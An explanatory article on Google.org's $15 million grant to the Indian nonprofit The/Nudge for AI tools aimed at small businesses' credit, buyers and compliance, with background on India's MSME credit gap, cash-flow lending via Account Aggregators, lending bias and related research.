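# Google's $15 million for Indian small businesses and its AI training for teachers

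## What did Google announce in October 2026, and how large is it?

In mid-October 2026 Google promised $15 million to The/Nudge, an Indian nonprofit that works on poverty, for artificial intelligence (AI) tools to help small businesses. Nobody has yet named the tools. The money comes from Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. Separately, Google said at the same time that it would extend the Google AI Educator Series, its free programme of short courses that teach educators to use its AI tools, to more Indian states and languages.

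The main news of the day was a sorghum project, rather than either promise. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind ties up with ICRISAT to develop plant genome atlas* (2026), a report of 15 October that quotes a Google blog post, is mostly about this project, in which Google.org and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, are backing a public genetic catalogue of the crop with a research institute in Hyderabad. The report covers the small-business grant in two sentences near the end. *Google Announces $15 Million Funding for Indian MSMEs* (Nayak, 2026), published a day later, puts the grant first. It also lists support for educators in 100 Atal Tinkering Labs (government-supported school workshops where pupils build and experiment) and a research collaboration with IIT Bombay, an engineering university. The grant was therefore one of several announcements, most of which concerned farming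 and education.

Google describes the grant's three aims in a single sentence, which Business Standard quotes. The first is formal credit, meaning loans from banks and other regulated lenders rather than from moneylenders, traders or relatives. The second is "market discovery", which means finding new buyers. The third is compliance, which covers registrations, licences and tax returns, including those for the goods and services tax (GST). For example, a tailor with a small workshop might want a loan for a second machine, a customer outside the neighbourhood, and a way to file GST returns without paying an accountant.

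Google says the $15 million will fund the development of "scalable AI tools". On this wording, The/Nudge will spend the money on software rather than lend it, and a firm that gets a loan with the help of one of these tools will still be borrowing from a lender on that lender's terms.

Google's *New partnerships to support India’s educators and learners* (2026) announced the Indian version of the teacher training series in May, at an education conference in London. The series began in the United States as training in Gemini, Google's family of AI models and the assistant built on them. Five Indian states took part at first. In October, according to Business Standard, Google added Bihar and Madhya Pradesh and opened the series online to anyone in the country. Nayak also names Sikkim and the Ministry of Skill Development as partners, and reports that the self-paced online course was available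 in English, with versions in six Indian languages to follow later that month.

The October announcement included some deals that state governments had already made public. Free Press Journal's *Bihar Finalises Google MoU To Train Teachers In AI* (2026) reported the Bihar agreement on 5 September, and Hindustan Times' *Sikkim govt to collaborate with Google to promote AI in higher education* (2026) reported the Sikkim agreement on 7 October.

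The reports also give no figure for the Indian training. The nearest figure is the $4 million from Google.org to Digital Promise, an American education nonprofit, to bring the same series to teachers and faculty, reported in *Expanding free AI training for educators*, a Google post from September (Johnson, 2026). That money is not a budget for India, and it would be a mistake to add it to the $15 million or to assume that the $15 million pays for any of the training. The discussion of size below covers only the small-business grant.

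### Which firms, and how many

MSME stands for micro, small or medium enterprise. In India the term has a legal meaning. The government sorts firms by what they have invested in plant, machinery or equipment and by what they sell in a year, and it raised the ceilings with effect from 1 April 2025:

| Class | Investment, up to | Annual turnover, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | ₹2.5 crore | ₹10 crore |
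| Small | ₹25 crore | ₹100 crore |
| Medium | ₹125 crore | ₹500 crore |

A crore is 10 million. A firm has to stay under both ceilings to remain in its class, and going over either one moves it up. At around 92 rupees to the dollar, a "micro" enterprise can have sales of more than $1 million a year and a "medium" one can have sales of about $54 million. The same word also covers a person selling vegetables from a cart. A tool that suits one end of that range is unlikely to suit the other, and Google has not indicated which end it has in mind. (It speaks of "small enterprises", which in Indian law is the middle class of the three, though the company probably means it loosely.)

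India is usually said to have 63 million small businesses. The Michael & Susan Dell Foundation's *Financial Services India* gives that number and attributes to these firms nearly 30% of India's GDP and a third of its workforce. These are a charity's rounded figures, and the count is old. It matches a 2015–16 government sample survey, which found about 63.4 million such enterprises, more than 99% of them micro. A newer government survey, for 2023–24, found roughly 73 million unincorporated businesses outside farming and construction. The two surveys cover similar kinds of businesses and leave out registered companies, so their counts are broadly comparable, and 63 million is now on the low side. In both surveys, the typical business has one owner and no hired workers.

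Whether India has 63 or 73 million MSMEs barely matters for judging the size of the grant. The kinds of businesses in that total matter more, because nearly all of the 63 million are smaller than the small factories that a headline about "India's MSMEs" brings to mind.

### The sum in rupees

Nayak's article converts $15 million into "approximately Rs 1,420 crore", which is ten times too much. The right figure is about Rs 142 crore. Rs 1,420 crore is 14.2 billion rupees, which would imply an exchange rate of about 947 rupees to the dollar, far weaker than the rupee has ever been.

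*Google Bets Big On India's AI Future* (Free Press Journal, November 2026) valued a $5 million Google commitment to IIT Kharagpur at ₹46 crore, or 92 rupees to the dollar. At that rate, $15 million is ₹138 crore, close to the ₹142 crore figure, which implies a rate of about 95. Rounding or exchange rate changes could explain the difference, which is too small to matter here. The error most likely came from writing "crore" instead of "million", since 1,420 million rupees would have been correct.

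The slip deserves correction because a grant of Rs 1,420 crore would be worth about $150 million, and readers would have quite different expectations of what The/Nudge can do.

### Twenty-four cents a firm

At $100 a firm, $15 million could serve 150,000 firms, about 0.24% of the 63 million enterprises. Nobody proposes to divide the money equally among all of them, but doing so would give each about 24 cents (some 22 rupees), or nearer 20 cents if there are 73 million firms.

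A figure of $100 per firm is fair for hands-on help and high for anything that runs mostly by itself. One of Google.org's own projects gives a rough guide. Google's *Preparing Asia Pacific’s workforce for the AI future* describes $10 million in additional support for AVPN, a network of social investors in Asia, to train 720,000 workers and 100,000 MSMEs across the region. That would be $100 per firm if all the money went to firms. Some of it must go to training workers, so the planned spending per firm must be lower, perhaps much lower. If a firm costs no more to train than a worker, the average is about $12. But the grant is described as additional, so earlier money may also be funding the goal, and an AI training course takes less work than getting a firm through a loan application.

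If The/Nudge lent out the whole Rs 142 crore in loans of one lakh (Rs 100,000, or about $1,090) each, it could make around 14,000 loans before it had to wait for repayments. India's credit gap, the difference between what viable firms need and what formal lenders supply, is hundreds of billions of dollars, so $15 million in loans would cover very little of it.

This is a reason to spend the money on software, and the case for the grant rests on it. Once a developer has built a tool that reads a shopkeeper's sales records and fills in a loan application, a second shopkeeper can use it at very little extra cost. The number of firms a grant can reach is roughly

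(grant − cost of building the tools) ÷ cost of serving one more firm.

Suppose The/Nudge spends $5 million on building the tools and $10 million on getting firms to use them (both numbers are invented). If each extra firm costs $100 to find, sign up and support, the $10 million covers 100,000 firms. At $10 per firm it covers a million, and at $1 it covers ten million, or about 16% of the 63 million. Doubling the distribution money to $20 million would only double these figures, whereas cutting the cost per firm from $100 to $1 multiplies the number of firms by a hundred. The key figure is therefore the cost of serving one more firm, and Google has not published an estimate of it.

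Someone other than the grant could also pay that cost. A bank earns interest when a tool helps it assess and lend to borrowers it previously had to turn away, so it has a reason to pay for the tool. A government that wants more firms to file taxes correctly has a reason to pay for a compliance assistant. In that case, the $15 million needs to cover only building the tools and running a convincing first trial, so its size relative to 63 million firms hardly matters.

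Entrepreneur India's *Google.org Pledges INR 85 Cr to Wadhwani AI* (2026) describes a similar Google.org grant of about $10 million, made in January to Wadhwani AI, an Indian nonprofit that builds AI for public services. The grant is meant to put adaptive learning technology into government platforms such as SWAYAM, the state's online course service. The stated aim is to benefit 75 million students and 1.8 million educators by 2027, which comes to 13 cents a person, compared with 24 cents a firm for the small-business grant. If so low a figure is plausible, it is only because the government platforms already exist and have users. The 75 million is also a target, and it doesn't show whether students will learn more.

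Google's *Powering India's AI Progress* (2025) reports that Khushi Baby, an Indian nonprofit whose software uses a set of open-source Google tools, carried out more than 35 million tuberculosis screenings in Rajasthan in a single year. So a nonprofit's software can reach tens of millions of people in India quickly, but this screening was part of a national campaign to eliminate the disease and was backed by a public health system. The number of screenings also doesn't show how many cases they found that doctors would otherwise have missed.

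Small firms have no such system to bring a tool to them. Some deal with a bank, some with an accountant, and many with neither. This seems to be the weakest point in the optimistic argument. Copying software costs little, but persuading the owner of a tea stall to trust it with the stall's accounts may be hard, and it tends to be hardest with exactly the firms that formal lenders have ignored. Each question a user asks a language model also costs somebody a little money, and that expense continues after the grant runs out.

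Much depends on The/Nudge, which has to find partners to deliver the tools. Founded in 2015 and based in Bengaluru, the organisation has run job training for young people and a programme that helps very poor rural households start earning. It has also supported other nonprofits and start-ups through incubators and prize competitions. This support work is probably the most relevant, since choosing and backing other people's projects is one obvious way to spend $15 million on software. Technology for lending to small firms differs from its other work. Neither Business Standard nor Nayak describes this record or cites a measured result from it, so the announcement gives little reason to expect either success or failure.

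### Large for Google.org, small for Google

$15 million is a lot compared with Google's other recent gifts in India. The December 2025 post that mentions Khushi Baby also announced $8 million from Google.org for four government-established AI centres, which work on non-communicable disease, city government, education and farming. Wadhwani AI was to receive $2.5 million to pilot HealthVaani, an assistant for community health and childcare workers, and $2 million for Garuda, a language model that will power a farming advice app. Together, these grants total $12.5 million, less than The/Nudge is getting by itself.

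The January grant to Wadhwani AI is the closest in size. Google's India head, Preeti Lobana, put it at "nearly $10 million" in Outlook Business' *Google Commits $10Mn to Wadhwani AI Education*. The November commitment to IIT Kharagpur was a third the size of the grant to The/Nudge.

The/Nudge's $15 million is also ten times the average award in one group of the Google.org Accelerator for generative AI. Upsolve, an American nonprofit in that group, says its 20 organisations share $30 million, or $1.5 million each on average.

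Small business is not a new interest for the company either. Google's *Our commitment to Asia Pacific’s small businesses*, from 2022, counts just over $11 million in Google.org grants for underserved MSMEs since 2019, so a single Indian nonprofit is now receiving more than that whole three-year total. In India, Google (2021) had already presented credit for micro-enterprises as one of its aims, in the same year that it launched a $200 million investment fund as part of its pandemic support for small businesses. (An investment fund is a different kind of money from a grant, since an investor expects to get it back.)

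The $15 million grant is tiny compared with Google's commercial plans in India. Rediff's *How Google Sees AI Driving India's Economic Growth* (2026) reports that the company has committed $15 billion to digital and AI infrastructure there, a thousand times as much.

These comparisons suggest that the grant is a serious commitment by Google.org's own standards, and that a donor would normally have a fairly detailed plan for such a grant. They don't indicate whether the grant will work.

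### What Google has not disclosed

If such a plan exists, the press has reported little of it, though Google's full blog post may include more detail. Business Standard and Nayak give the sum, the recipient and the three aims, but leave out most of what a reader would need to judge the grant later.

They give no duration for the funding. Spread over three years, $15 million is $5 million a year; over five, it is $3 million. Either amount would pay for a decent software team, but only the larger would leave much for field staff. The duration also determines when it is fair to expect results.

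They don't explain how The/Nudge will choose the tools. It could write the software itself, hire a technology firm, or hold a competition and pass the money on to the winners, as it has done in other fields. A single in-house product may be the wrong one, and a dozen small awards may lead only to pilots that nobody has the money to expand.

The announcement gives no target, which is more surprising than its other omissions because Google.org usually sets one. The education grant to Wadhwani AI had a target of 75 million students, and the AVPN funding had a target of 100,000 firms. A target would also need a definition of "firms reached", which can mean firms that downloaded an app, used it more than once, or got a loan they would not otherwise have got. The last group could be a hundredth the size of the first.

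The announcement also doesn't mention an evaluation. Counting loans among the tool's users would not be enough, since the owners who try a borrowing tool are mostly people who were already looking for a loan, and some of them would have found one anyway. Measuring the tool's effect requires comparing its users with similar firms that did not have it. The cleanest way to do this is a randomised trial, which assigns firms to a programme by chance so that any difference in outcome can be attributed to the programme. Trials are much easier to set up before a tool launches than after, so if The/Nudge intends to run one, it should be planning it now.

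Finally, neither report mentions any requirement that the tools use Gemini or run on Google's cloud service. Past grants have involved Google's products, however. HealthVaani uses one Gemini model to translate, write and moderate its answers and another to look up the material for them. Organisations in Upsolve's group receive Google Cloud credits along with their cash. *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*, a page on a $30 million programme for government services, promises recipients free technical support from Google's AI experts, who presumably know Google's systems best. Such help could lead a grantee to use Google's products even if its contract didn't require them, so even a published contract might not show which company's models Indian shopkeepers end up using.

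## Why do small Indian firms struggle to borrow, and what can AI change?

A small firm can make steady profits and still fail to get a bank loan because the bank has no cheap way to learn about those profits. *Bridging the credit gap* (Rao, 2025), a speech by a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and banking regulator, lists this lack of information and excessive paperwork among the main obstacles for micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs).

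Lenders who know little about a borrower usually ask for collateral, which is property they can sell if the borrower stops paying. A grocer who rents the shop and has spent the family's savings on rice and cooking oil to sell has little to pledge. A record of earlier loans would help, but a firm can build one only by borrowing, and around 25% of Indian adults have institutional credit, according to a Reserve Bank of India speech. The grocer's financial records are probably limited too, because some customers pay in cash, the shop and the household share a bank account, and no auditor has ever checked them.

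*Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) gives the standard explanation for why a bank refuses some borrowers instead of charging them more. As the interest rate rises, careful borrowers drop out, and those who stay tend to have riskier plans. Past some point a higher rate lowers the bank's profit, so the bank does better by turning some people away, including some who would have paid.

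Checking a borrower can also cost a bank more than a small loan earns. Suppose the bank spends Rs 3,000 (an invented figure) on visiting a shop and checking its papers. On a one-year loan of Rs 50,000, repaid monthly, the average balance is about Rs 27,000, and a margin of 6 percentage points over the bank's cost of funds earns roughly Rs 1,600. The bank loses money even if the borrower never misses a payment. On a loan of Rs 50 lakh, the same margin earns more than Rs 1.6 lakh, far more than the cost of the visit. Most MSME loans are small: micro firms hold over 92% of the accounts but only 24% of the money outstanding, according to IFSA Network.

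Small firms can get some loans without collateral. Since 2010 the RBI has barred banks from demanding collateral on loans of up to Rs 10 lakh to micro and small enterprises, and the government's Mudra scheme offers collateral-free loans of up to Rs 20 lakh. The Press Information Bureau's *Financial Inclusion in India* (2026) reports 57.79 crore Mudra loans by March 2026, worth Rs 40.07 lakh crore. The average loan was about Rs 69,000, which may cover a season's stock but won't buy much machinery.

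There is good evidence that at least some Indian firms could use more credit than they get. In *Do Firms Want to Borrow More?* (2014), Banerjee and Duflo studied a 1998 rule change that made somewhat larger firms eligible for the lending that Indian banks must direct to favoured sectors. The newly eligible firms borrowed more and expanded, rather than just replacing expensive loans with cheaper ones, which suggests that lack of credit had been holding them back. However, these firms already had a bank and were much bigger than a grocer's shop.

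### The $130–170 billion estimate

On 13 May 2026, India's Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, released a background note on AI and finance. *AI Powered Financial Inclusion in India*, a page on the government-run information portal Vikaspedia, reproduces the text. According to the note, lenders that use AI could release "an estimated credit gap of USD 130-170 billion in economic value". This phrase confuses a credit gap, which is missing lending, with economic value, which is what firms produce. Most press reports took the figure to be the credit gap, as in Lokmat Times' *AI-driven lending models can unlock USD 170 bn MSME credit gap* (2026).

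The note gives no method. The range almost certainly comes from the World Economic Forum's *Transforming Small Businesses* (2025), a playbook written with the office of the government's chief scientific adviser. In the playbook, $130–170 billion is the value that better access to credit could add, and the credit gap is $530 billion.

To convert lending into output, the Forum assumes an incremental capital-output ratio of 2, meaning that every $2 of extra capital produces $1 of extra output. An extra $130–170 billion of output would then need $260–340 billion of new lending. That is about half to two-thirds of the $530 billion, a share the playbook doesn't state but which follows from its other numbers. The calculation seems to treat every new loan as new investment. If a firm uses a bank loan to pay off a moneylender, it has no more capital than before, and its gain is the interest it saves.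 That saving can still be substantial, because the Forum puts informal rates 12–16% above formal ones. If this means percentage points, as it presumably does, the firm would save Rs 12,000–16,000 a year on a steady balance of Rs 1 lakh.

Two further details in the playbook make the headline look weaker. The Forum expects only about $6 billion of the value by 2030. It assumes that 20% of firms will adopt AI, and to only 20% of its full depth, which gives 4% of the $150 billion midpoint. Its source for the $530 billion gap is a 2024 blog post by CredAble, which sells working-capital finance and so has a commercial interest in the gap looking large.

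Other estimates of the gap differ by a factor of three:

| Estimate | Gap, Rs lakh crore | At 92 rupees to the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| International Finance Corporation, 2018 | 25.8 | $280 billion |
| SIDBI, 2025 | 30 | $326 billion |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | 49 | $530 billion |
| NITI Aayog, 2025 | 80 | $870 billion |

(SIDBI is the state-owned development bank for small industry, whose figure appears in Outlook Business' *Can Digital Push Drive MSME Boom While Credit Gap Persists?*. NITI Aayog is the government's policy think tank, and Entrepreneur India's *India’s INR 80 Lakh Crore Credit Problem For MSMEs* discusses its number.)

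Much of the difference comes from whose demand is counted. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, put total demand for debt at Rs 69.3 lakh crore in its 2018 study, *Financing India's MSMEs*. It then excluded firms that were failing, too new, or unlikely to want a bank loan, which left Rs 36.7 lakh crore. Formal lenders supplied Rs 10.9 lakh crore, leaving a gap of Rs 25.8 lakh crore. Without the exclusions, the gap would have been Rs 58.4 lakh crore. The smaller figure is better for judging a lending tool, since no tool should help a failing firm borrow. But whether a tool can pick out the firms that would repay matters more than the exact size of the gap.

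### From a shop's records to a loan

Cash-flow lending means judging a firm by its recorded sales, payments and tax filings instead of collateral or a long credit history. Rediff's *How Account Aggregator Can Boost Credit For Gig Workers* (2026) reported that Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, argued in October for a move from asset-based to cash-flow lending. In India, cash-flow lending usually starts with the borrower's consent.

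The grocer applies on a phone, and the lender asks for, say, twelve months of bank statements. The request goes through an Account Aggregator, a company the RBI licenses to pass financial data between institutions. The grocer sees what data the lender wants, why and for how long, and approves or refuses. If the grocer approves, the bank encrypts the statements and sends them through the aggregator, which cannot read them. They are much harder to forge than the photocopies they replace. The lender can get GST returns the same way, because the tax network now provides data too. Rao expects this to help cash-flow lending to MSMEs in particular.

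The Unified Lending Interface (ULI) is a public platform that lets lenders fetch many kinds of data about a borrower, including identity checks, land records and satellite services, through one connection instead of a separate one for each source. Land records are more useful for a farm loan than for a loan to a grocer, but the lender saves on set-up costs for both.

Next, the lender's software turns the raw records into features, which are measures that might predict repayment. Typical features are average monthly receipts, how much those receipts vary, how often the account runs close to zero, bounced payments, and whether the sales in the GST returns match the money arriving at the bank. A model then combines the features into a probability of default. In logistic regression, the simplest common model, the software multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score *s*,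 and converts it into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s). The weights come from past borrowers whose outcomes the lender already knows. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about five in every hundred firms given a 5% risk will fail to repay.

The data on past borrowers is a weak spot because it covers only people whom someone decided to lend to. A lender that has never lent to tea stalls has no record of whether they repay, so the model's estimate for one is partly a guess.

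In practice, AI often does only part of the work of assessing borrowers. *Cracking the Credit Code*, an IFC report (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), mapped 448 firms around the world that score borrowers on unconventional data, and drew on interviews with more than 30 specialists. Transaction records were the most common input. Most firms used some AI, but many relied on fixed rules or a mixture of rules and machine learning, and fully automatic decisions were rare. One exception is Eshandi, a lender in Zambia, which approves very small loans without human review when its model's score exceeds 0.9.

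Finally, the lender decides whether to lend, how much, and at what interest rate. The firm's cash flow limits the size of the loan, and its probability of default mostly determines the rate.

### How much lending works this way already

By the end of December 2025, the RBI had registered 17 aggregators for the Account Aggregator network and 252.9 million users had linked accounts, according to Vikaspedia. Some people may be counted twice, since customers have often had to register with more than one aggregator. IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem drives Rs 3.82 lakh crore loans in FY26* (2026) reported that lenders used the network for an estimated 3.68 crore loans worth Rs 3.82 lakh crore in the financial year to March 2026. That is 8.4% of retail and MSME lending by value and 11.8% by number of loans, with an average loan of a little over Rs 1 lakh. These totals don't measure new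 credit for small firms, because they include personal loans and loans to borrowers who would have got the money anyway with paper statements.

ULI is at an earlier stage. In December 2025, 64 lenders, 41 of them banks, were using more than 136 of its data services for 12 kinds of loan. The government gave no count of borrowers. The RBI was still pushing banks to use ULI in September 2026, when another deputy governor, Rohit Jain, told those in Jammu and Kashmir to process more loans through it, according to Prokerala's *RBI Dy Guv reviews banking in J&K* (2026).

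Two changes to the aggregators could affect small loans. The RBI is letting them work with each other from the end of December 2026, so that a customer of one can reach data held through another. Business Standard's *Interoperability within AA network may reduce drop-offs at lender's end* (2026) suggests that fewer applicants will then give up halfway. But lenders are also losing their free access to the data. Business Standard's *Account aggregator network's new pricing model rollout postponed by a month* (2026) reported that Sahamati, the network's industry alliance, had delayed its new pricing model by a month, to 1 December. A fee that is negligible on a home loan could take a significant share of the margin on a loan of Rs 20,000.

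### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A grocer sells Rs 3,00,000 of goods a month and pays Rs 2,40,000 for them. Rent, electricity and a helper cost Rs 25,000, which leaves Rs 35,000. The family lives on Rs 20,000 of that, so Rs 15,000 is left over.

A cautious lender might allow half of the free cash, Rs 7,500, as the monthly instalment. The grocer keeps a fifth of sales after paying for stock, so sales could fall by 12.5% before the grocer had to choose between the instalment and the family's food. At 24% a year (2% a month), twelve of these instalments would repay a loan of about Rs 79,300. The grocer would pay back Rs 90,000, including about Rs 10,700 in interest.

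The lender's expected loss is

probability of default × balance owed at default × share of it never recovered.

Say the grocer would owe Rs 50,000 at the time of a default and the lender would recover a fifth of it. Each default then costs Rs 40,000. Out of the Rs 10,700 in interest the lender pays about Rs 4,000 for its own funds, leaving Rs 6,700 to cover losses and handling. The table compares a lender that spends Rs 3,000 on handling the loan by hand with one that spends Rs 500 because the data arrive automatically. (For simplicity it ignores the interest that defaulters never pay.)

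| Probability of default | Expected loss | Left over, handled by hand | Left over, handled digitally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Rs 800 | Rs 2,900 | Rs 5,400 |
| 5% | Rs 2,000 | Rs 1,700 | Rs 4,200 |
| 10% | Rs 4,000 | –Rs 300 | Rs 2,200 |
| 20% | Rs 8,000 | –Rs 4,300 | –Rs 1,800 |

Cheaper handling alone raises the highest risk that the lender can accept from about 9% to about 15%. Better information helps the lender tell safer borrowers from riskier ones. Suppose half of all such grocers have a 4% chance of default and half have a 20% chance. A lender that handles loans by hand and can't tell them apart sees an average risk of 12%. It would lose Rs 1,100 a loan, so it refuses everybody. A digital lender with a model that separates the two groups lends to the safer grocers and earns Rs 4,600 on each.

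The riskier half still cannot borrow at this interest rate. An extra 4 percentage points would roughly cover the loss on paper, but the argument from 1981 applies here, because some of the better borrowers would go elsewhere. A lender with a more accurate model also refuses some people whom a less informed lender would have accepted.

### What a language model could add

A scoring model can do all of this without a chatbot. It takes in numbers and produces a probability, and lenders have used simple versions for decades. A large language model, the kind of system behind Gemini, works with text and speech, so it is better suited to the steps before and after scoring.

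Before a loan application is scored, a language model can explain in Marathi or Odia what a form asks for, point out a missing document, and tell the owner what a consent request covers. It can also sort messy records. Singhal and ElShazly describe Manda, a firm in Argentina that uses language processing to categorize bank transactions and then applies fixed rules to the totals. After the scoring, a language model could explain a refusal in words the owner understands if it has the lender's actual reasons. Without them, it may well make up plausible ones. In February 2026, the RBI and the government's language-technology division agreed to build "Banking BHASHINI", a language model for banking, as part of a plan to offer services in all 22 scheduled languages in India's constitution.

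For The/Nudge, helping owners apply for loans looks more realistic than scoring their credit. Only institutions under a financial regulator can request data through an Account Aggregator, and a nonprofit has no history of loans and defaults to train a scoring model on. It could build an application assistant and leave the credit decision to partner banks. But the assistant would help only owners who had been held back by paperwork or language. It can't improve a shop's weak cash flow, and if it makes every application look equally tidy, lenders may start to ignore tidiness.

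### What studies of such lending have found

The evidence on predicting default is stronger than the evidence on firm growth. The closest Indian evidence is *FinTech Lending and Cashless Payments*, a study by Ghosh, Vallee and Zeng of an online lender to small businesses. Firms that made more of their payments electronically were more likely to get a loan and less likely to default, and the pattern was stronger for payment methods that leave more precise records. The study was not an experiment, so the pattern may arise because better-run firms prefer electronic payment. If so, the records would still help a lender choose borrowers, but persuading a shop to give up cash would not make it a safer borrower.

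The best evidence on whether automated lending helps firms grow comes from China. In *FinTech Credit and Entrepreneurial Growth*, Hau, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied vendors on Alibaba's retail platform, where an algorithm offered credit lines to those whose scores passed a cut-off. Vendors just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical, so comparing them comes close to a randomised trial. Access to credit raised sales growth and customer ratings, especially for vendors with little collateral. But Alibaba had an advantage over an Indian bank because it ran the marketplace. It saw sales as they happened, and vendors who defaulted risked trouble with the platform they sold on.

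Indian randomised trials have tested small loans, though without AI or cash-flow scoring. In *The Miracle of Microfinance?* (2015), Banerjee, Duflo, Glennerster and Kinnan followed more than 6,800 households in 104 Hyderabad neighbourhoods. A lottery chose half the neighbourhoods to get a microlender's branch first. Existing businesses there invested more and their profits rose, but the gains went mostly to those that were already the most profitable. Household consumption didn't rise noticeably. Cheaper lending to millions of one-person businesses would probably also have a large effect on a few and little on the rest.

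The repayment schedule also matters. Field, Pande, Papp and Rigol (2013) randomly gave some of 845 borrowers in Kolkata a two-month grace period before the first instalment. The borrowers given the grace period invested more and later had higher profits, but more of them defaulted. A lender that can see a shop's monthly cash flow could in principle offer a grace period only where the extra risk is worth taking. That seems a promising use of the data, though none of these studies tests it, and none covers loans made through Account Aggregators or ULI.

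### Firms without records

A grocer with Rs 36 lakh of sales a year, like the one above, doesn't normally have to register for GST, because the threshold for sellers of goods is Rs 40 lakh in most states. Only around 15 million taxpayers are registered, while official surveys put the number of small businesses at 63 to 73 million. Cash-flow lending could therefore help the better-documented minority but not the rest, who could end up worse off if banks start to treat a missing record as a bad sign.

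Digital payments weaken this objection considerably. UPI, India's instant payment system, handled 2,365.8 crore transactions in July 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. Unlike a seller who deals only in cash, a grocer who takes payments through a printed QR code builds a sales record without filing anything.

For that seller, a small guaranteed loan may be a better start than a more advanced model. The government's PM SVANidhi scheme lends street vendors Rs 15,000, then Rs 25,000, then Rs 50,000, with a government guarantee, so repaying one loan helps a vendor show they can repay the next. By May 2026 it had made over 1.12 crore loans to more than 75.5 lakh vendors. Those totals imply that at least about half of the vendors had taken only one loan and had not yet reached the larger amounts. RBI rules also require banks to direct 7.5% of their lending to micro enterprises. That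 gives banks a reason to look for small borrowers, but they can meet the quota by lending to those with the best records.

### Models that copy old prejudice

A lending model can discriminate even if it isn't given anyone's sex, caste or religion, because other data can stand in for them. A postcode may indicate a Muslim neighbourhood, and a woman whose customers pay into her husband's account will appear to have no sales. Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI, Finance, and Risk* (2026), which describes a research project on Indian digital lending, names such proxies as a main danger, along with decisions that nobody can explain. Using American mortgage data, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther found in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022) that switching to machine learning would benefit Black and Hispanic borrowers less than others, even though its predictions were more accurate overall.

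Human loan officers are not neutral either. Fisman, Paravisini and Vig's *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes* (2017) used the rotation of officers at an Indian bank to show that borrowers got more credit when the officer shared their religion or caste. Those borrowers also repaid better, which suggests that the officers had useful knowledge of their own communities that they lacked about others. Good transaction data might give lenders some of that knowledge about every applicant.

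The evidence that women benefit is encouraging but limited. At Eshandi, women scored slightly higher than men and were more likely to get repeat loans, and the Indian company Kaleidofin has facilitated more than seven million loans, mostly to women. Singhal and ElShazly rely largely on what lenders chose to share, and data on people who got loans can't show how many others a model wrongly refused. They also found that only 12% of the firms they mapped mention women in their public material, and they describe most of the gains for women as incidental.

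The RBI's safeguards against bias are less developed than its consumer protections. Rao calls for lenders to test and monitor their models for bias, and in August 2025 an RBI committee recommended that lenders adopt board-approved AI policies and audit their systems. These recommendations aren't binding unless the RBI turns them into rules. A useful rule would require lenders to report approval and default rates separately for men and women. The RBI's May 2025 digital-lending directions don't require this.

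### Loans that come too easily

India has already had one crisis over small loans. In 2010, after reports of over-indebted borrowers, harsh debt collection and suicides, the state of Andhra Pradesh nearly stopped microlending, and repayment there collapsed. The crisis showed the dangers of fast lending, but cutting off credit also did harm. Breza and Kinnan (2021) found that wages and consumption fell in districts outside the state whose lenders had been exposed to the crisis.

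Phone loans make borrowing faster still. The best direct test of their effects is a randomised trial in Nigeria by Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), who had a digital lender approve some applicants regardless of their credit scores. After about three months, the approved group reported greater well-being, and the researchers could rule out large effects on income or spending in either direction. This is mildly reassuring about a single loan over a short period, but it is little evidence about what happens to a shopkeeper who borrows from a fourth app to repay the third. Rao noted in July 2025 that lenders were updating India's credit records only once a fortnight, which would leave time to take several loans before any of them appeared in the records.

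The RBI's rules are much firmer on this point. Under the May 2025 directions, a digital lender must state the full annual cost of a loan up front, check the borrower's income and occupation, and send the money straight to the borrower's account. It may not raise a credit limit unless the borrower asks, and its app may not access the phone's contacts or call logs, which some collectors had used to shame people. Borrowers get at least a day to return the money without a penalty. In August 2026 the RBI also proposed common standards for how all regulated lenders calculate interest, as The Pioneer's *RBI drafts new lending norms, protect borrowers* (2026) reported.

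Lenders must keep a household's monthly repayments on all loans within half of its monthly income, but only if the household earns up to Rs 3 lakh a year. The grocer in the example clears Rs 4.2 lakh a year, so this cap doesn't apply, and the careful limit of Rs 7,500 a month would depend on the lender's own judgement.

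## Can AI help small firms find buyers, follow rules and earn more?

A loan for a second sewing machine helps a workshop only if it can sell the extra clothes. The Google grant's other two aims are to help firms find buyers and comply with rules, and AI can already do much of the routine writing, reading and sorting that both involve. There is much less evidence that using AI this way raises a small firm's profits. In the best-known trial of AI business advice, owners saw no detectable gain on average, and the weaker half lost money.

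### A buyer in another city

A workshop in Jaipur with 12 workers might make cotton kurtas (long shirts) and sell them to two local wholesalers. A shop in Chennai might pay more, but its owner doesn't know the workshop exists. To reach that shop, the workshop has to list its kurtas where the owner will see them, with sizes, fabric and decent photographs, and then answer questions from someone who may speak Tamil and little Hindi. The buyer has to trust a stranger to send 200 kurtas that match the sample, and the workshop has to trust the buyer to pay. Someone also has to deliver the order and handle returns.

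Small firms can earn much more when they get past these obstacles. In *Exporting and Firm Performance* (2017), Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman offered orders from foreign buyers to a random group of Egyptian rug makers. Their profits were 16–26% higher than those of rug makers who weren't offered orders, and their rugs got better. But a nonprofit and a local trader had found the buyers for them.

AI is most obviously useful for preparing product listings. From a photograph and a short voice note, a current model can write a title and description, choose a category and translate the result. A photograph doesn't show whether the dye runs, though, and if the owner doesn't mention the fabric, the model may describe a kurta as "pure cotton" because most similar kurtas are. Translation alone can increase trade. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) found that a better machine translation system on eBay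 increased exports through the site by 10.9%.

AI can also match a firm with tenders. Government policy requires central ministries and state-owned companies to buy at least 25% of their goods and services from micro and small enterprises, mostly through an online marketplace called GeM. Matching software converts each tender and the workshop's product list into strings of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. It ranks the tenders by how close their numbers are to those of the product list, then has to check conditions that the ranking doesn't cover. A tender for 5,000 cotton hospital gowns may rank near the top but be useless to a workshop of 12 people if the hospital wants all the gowns in two weeks.

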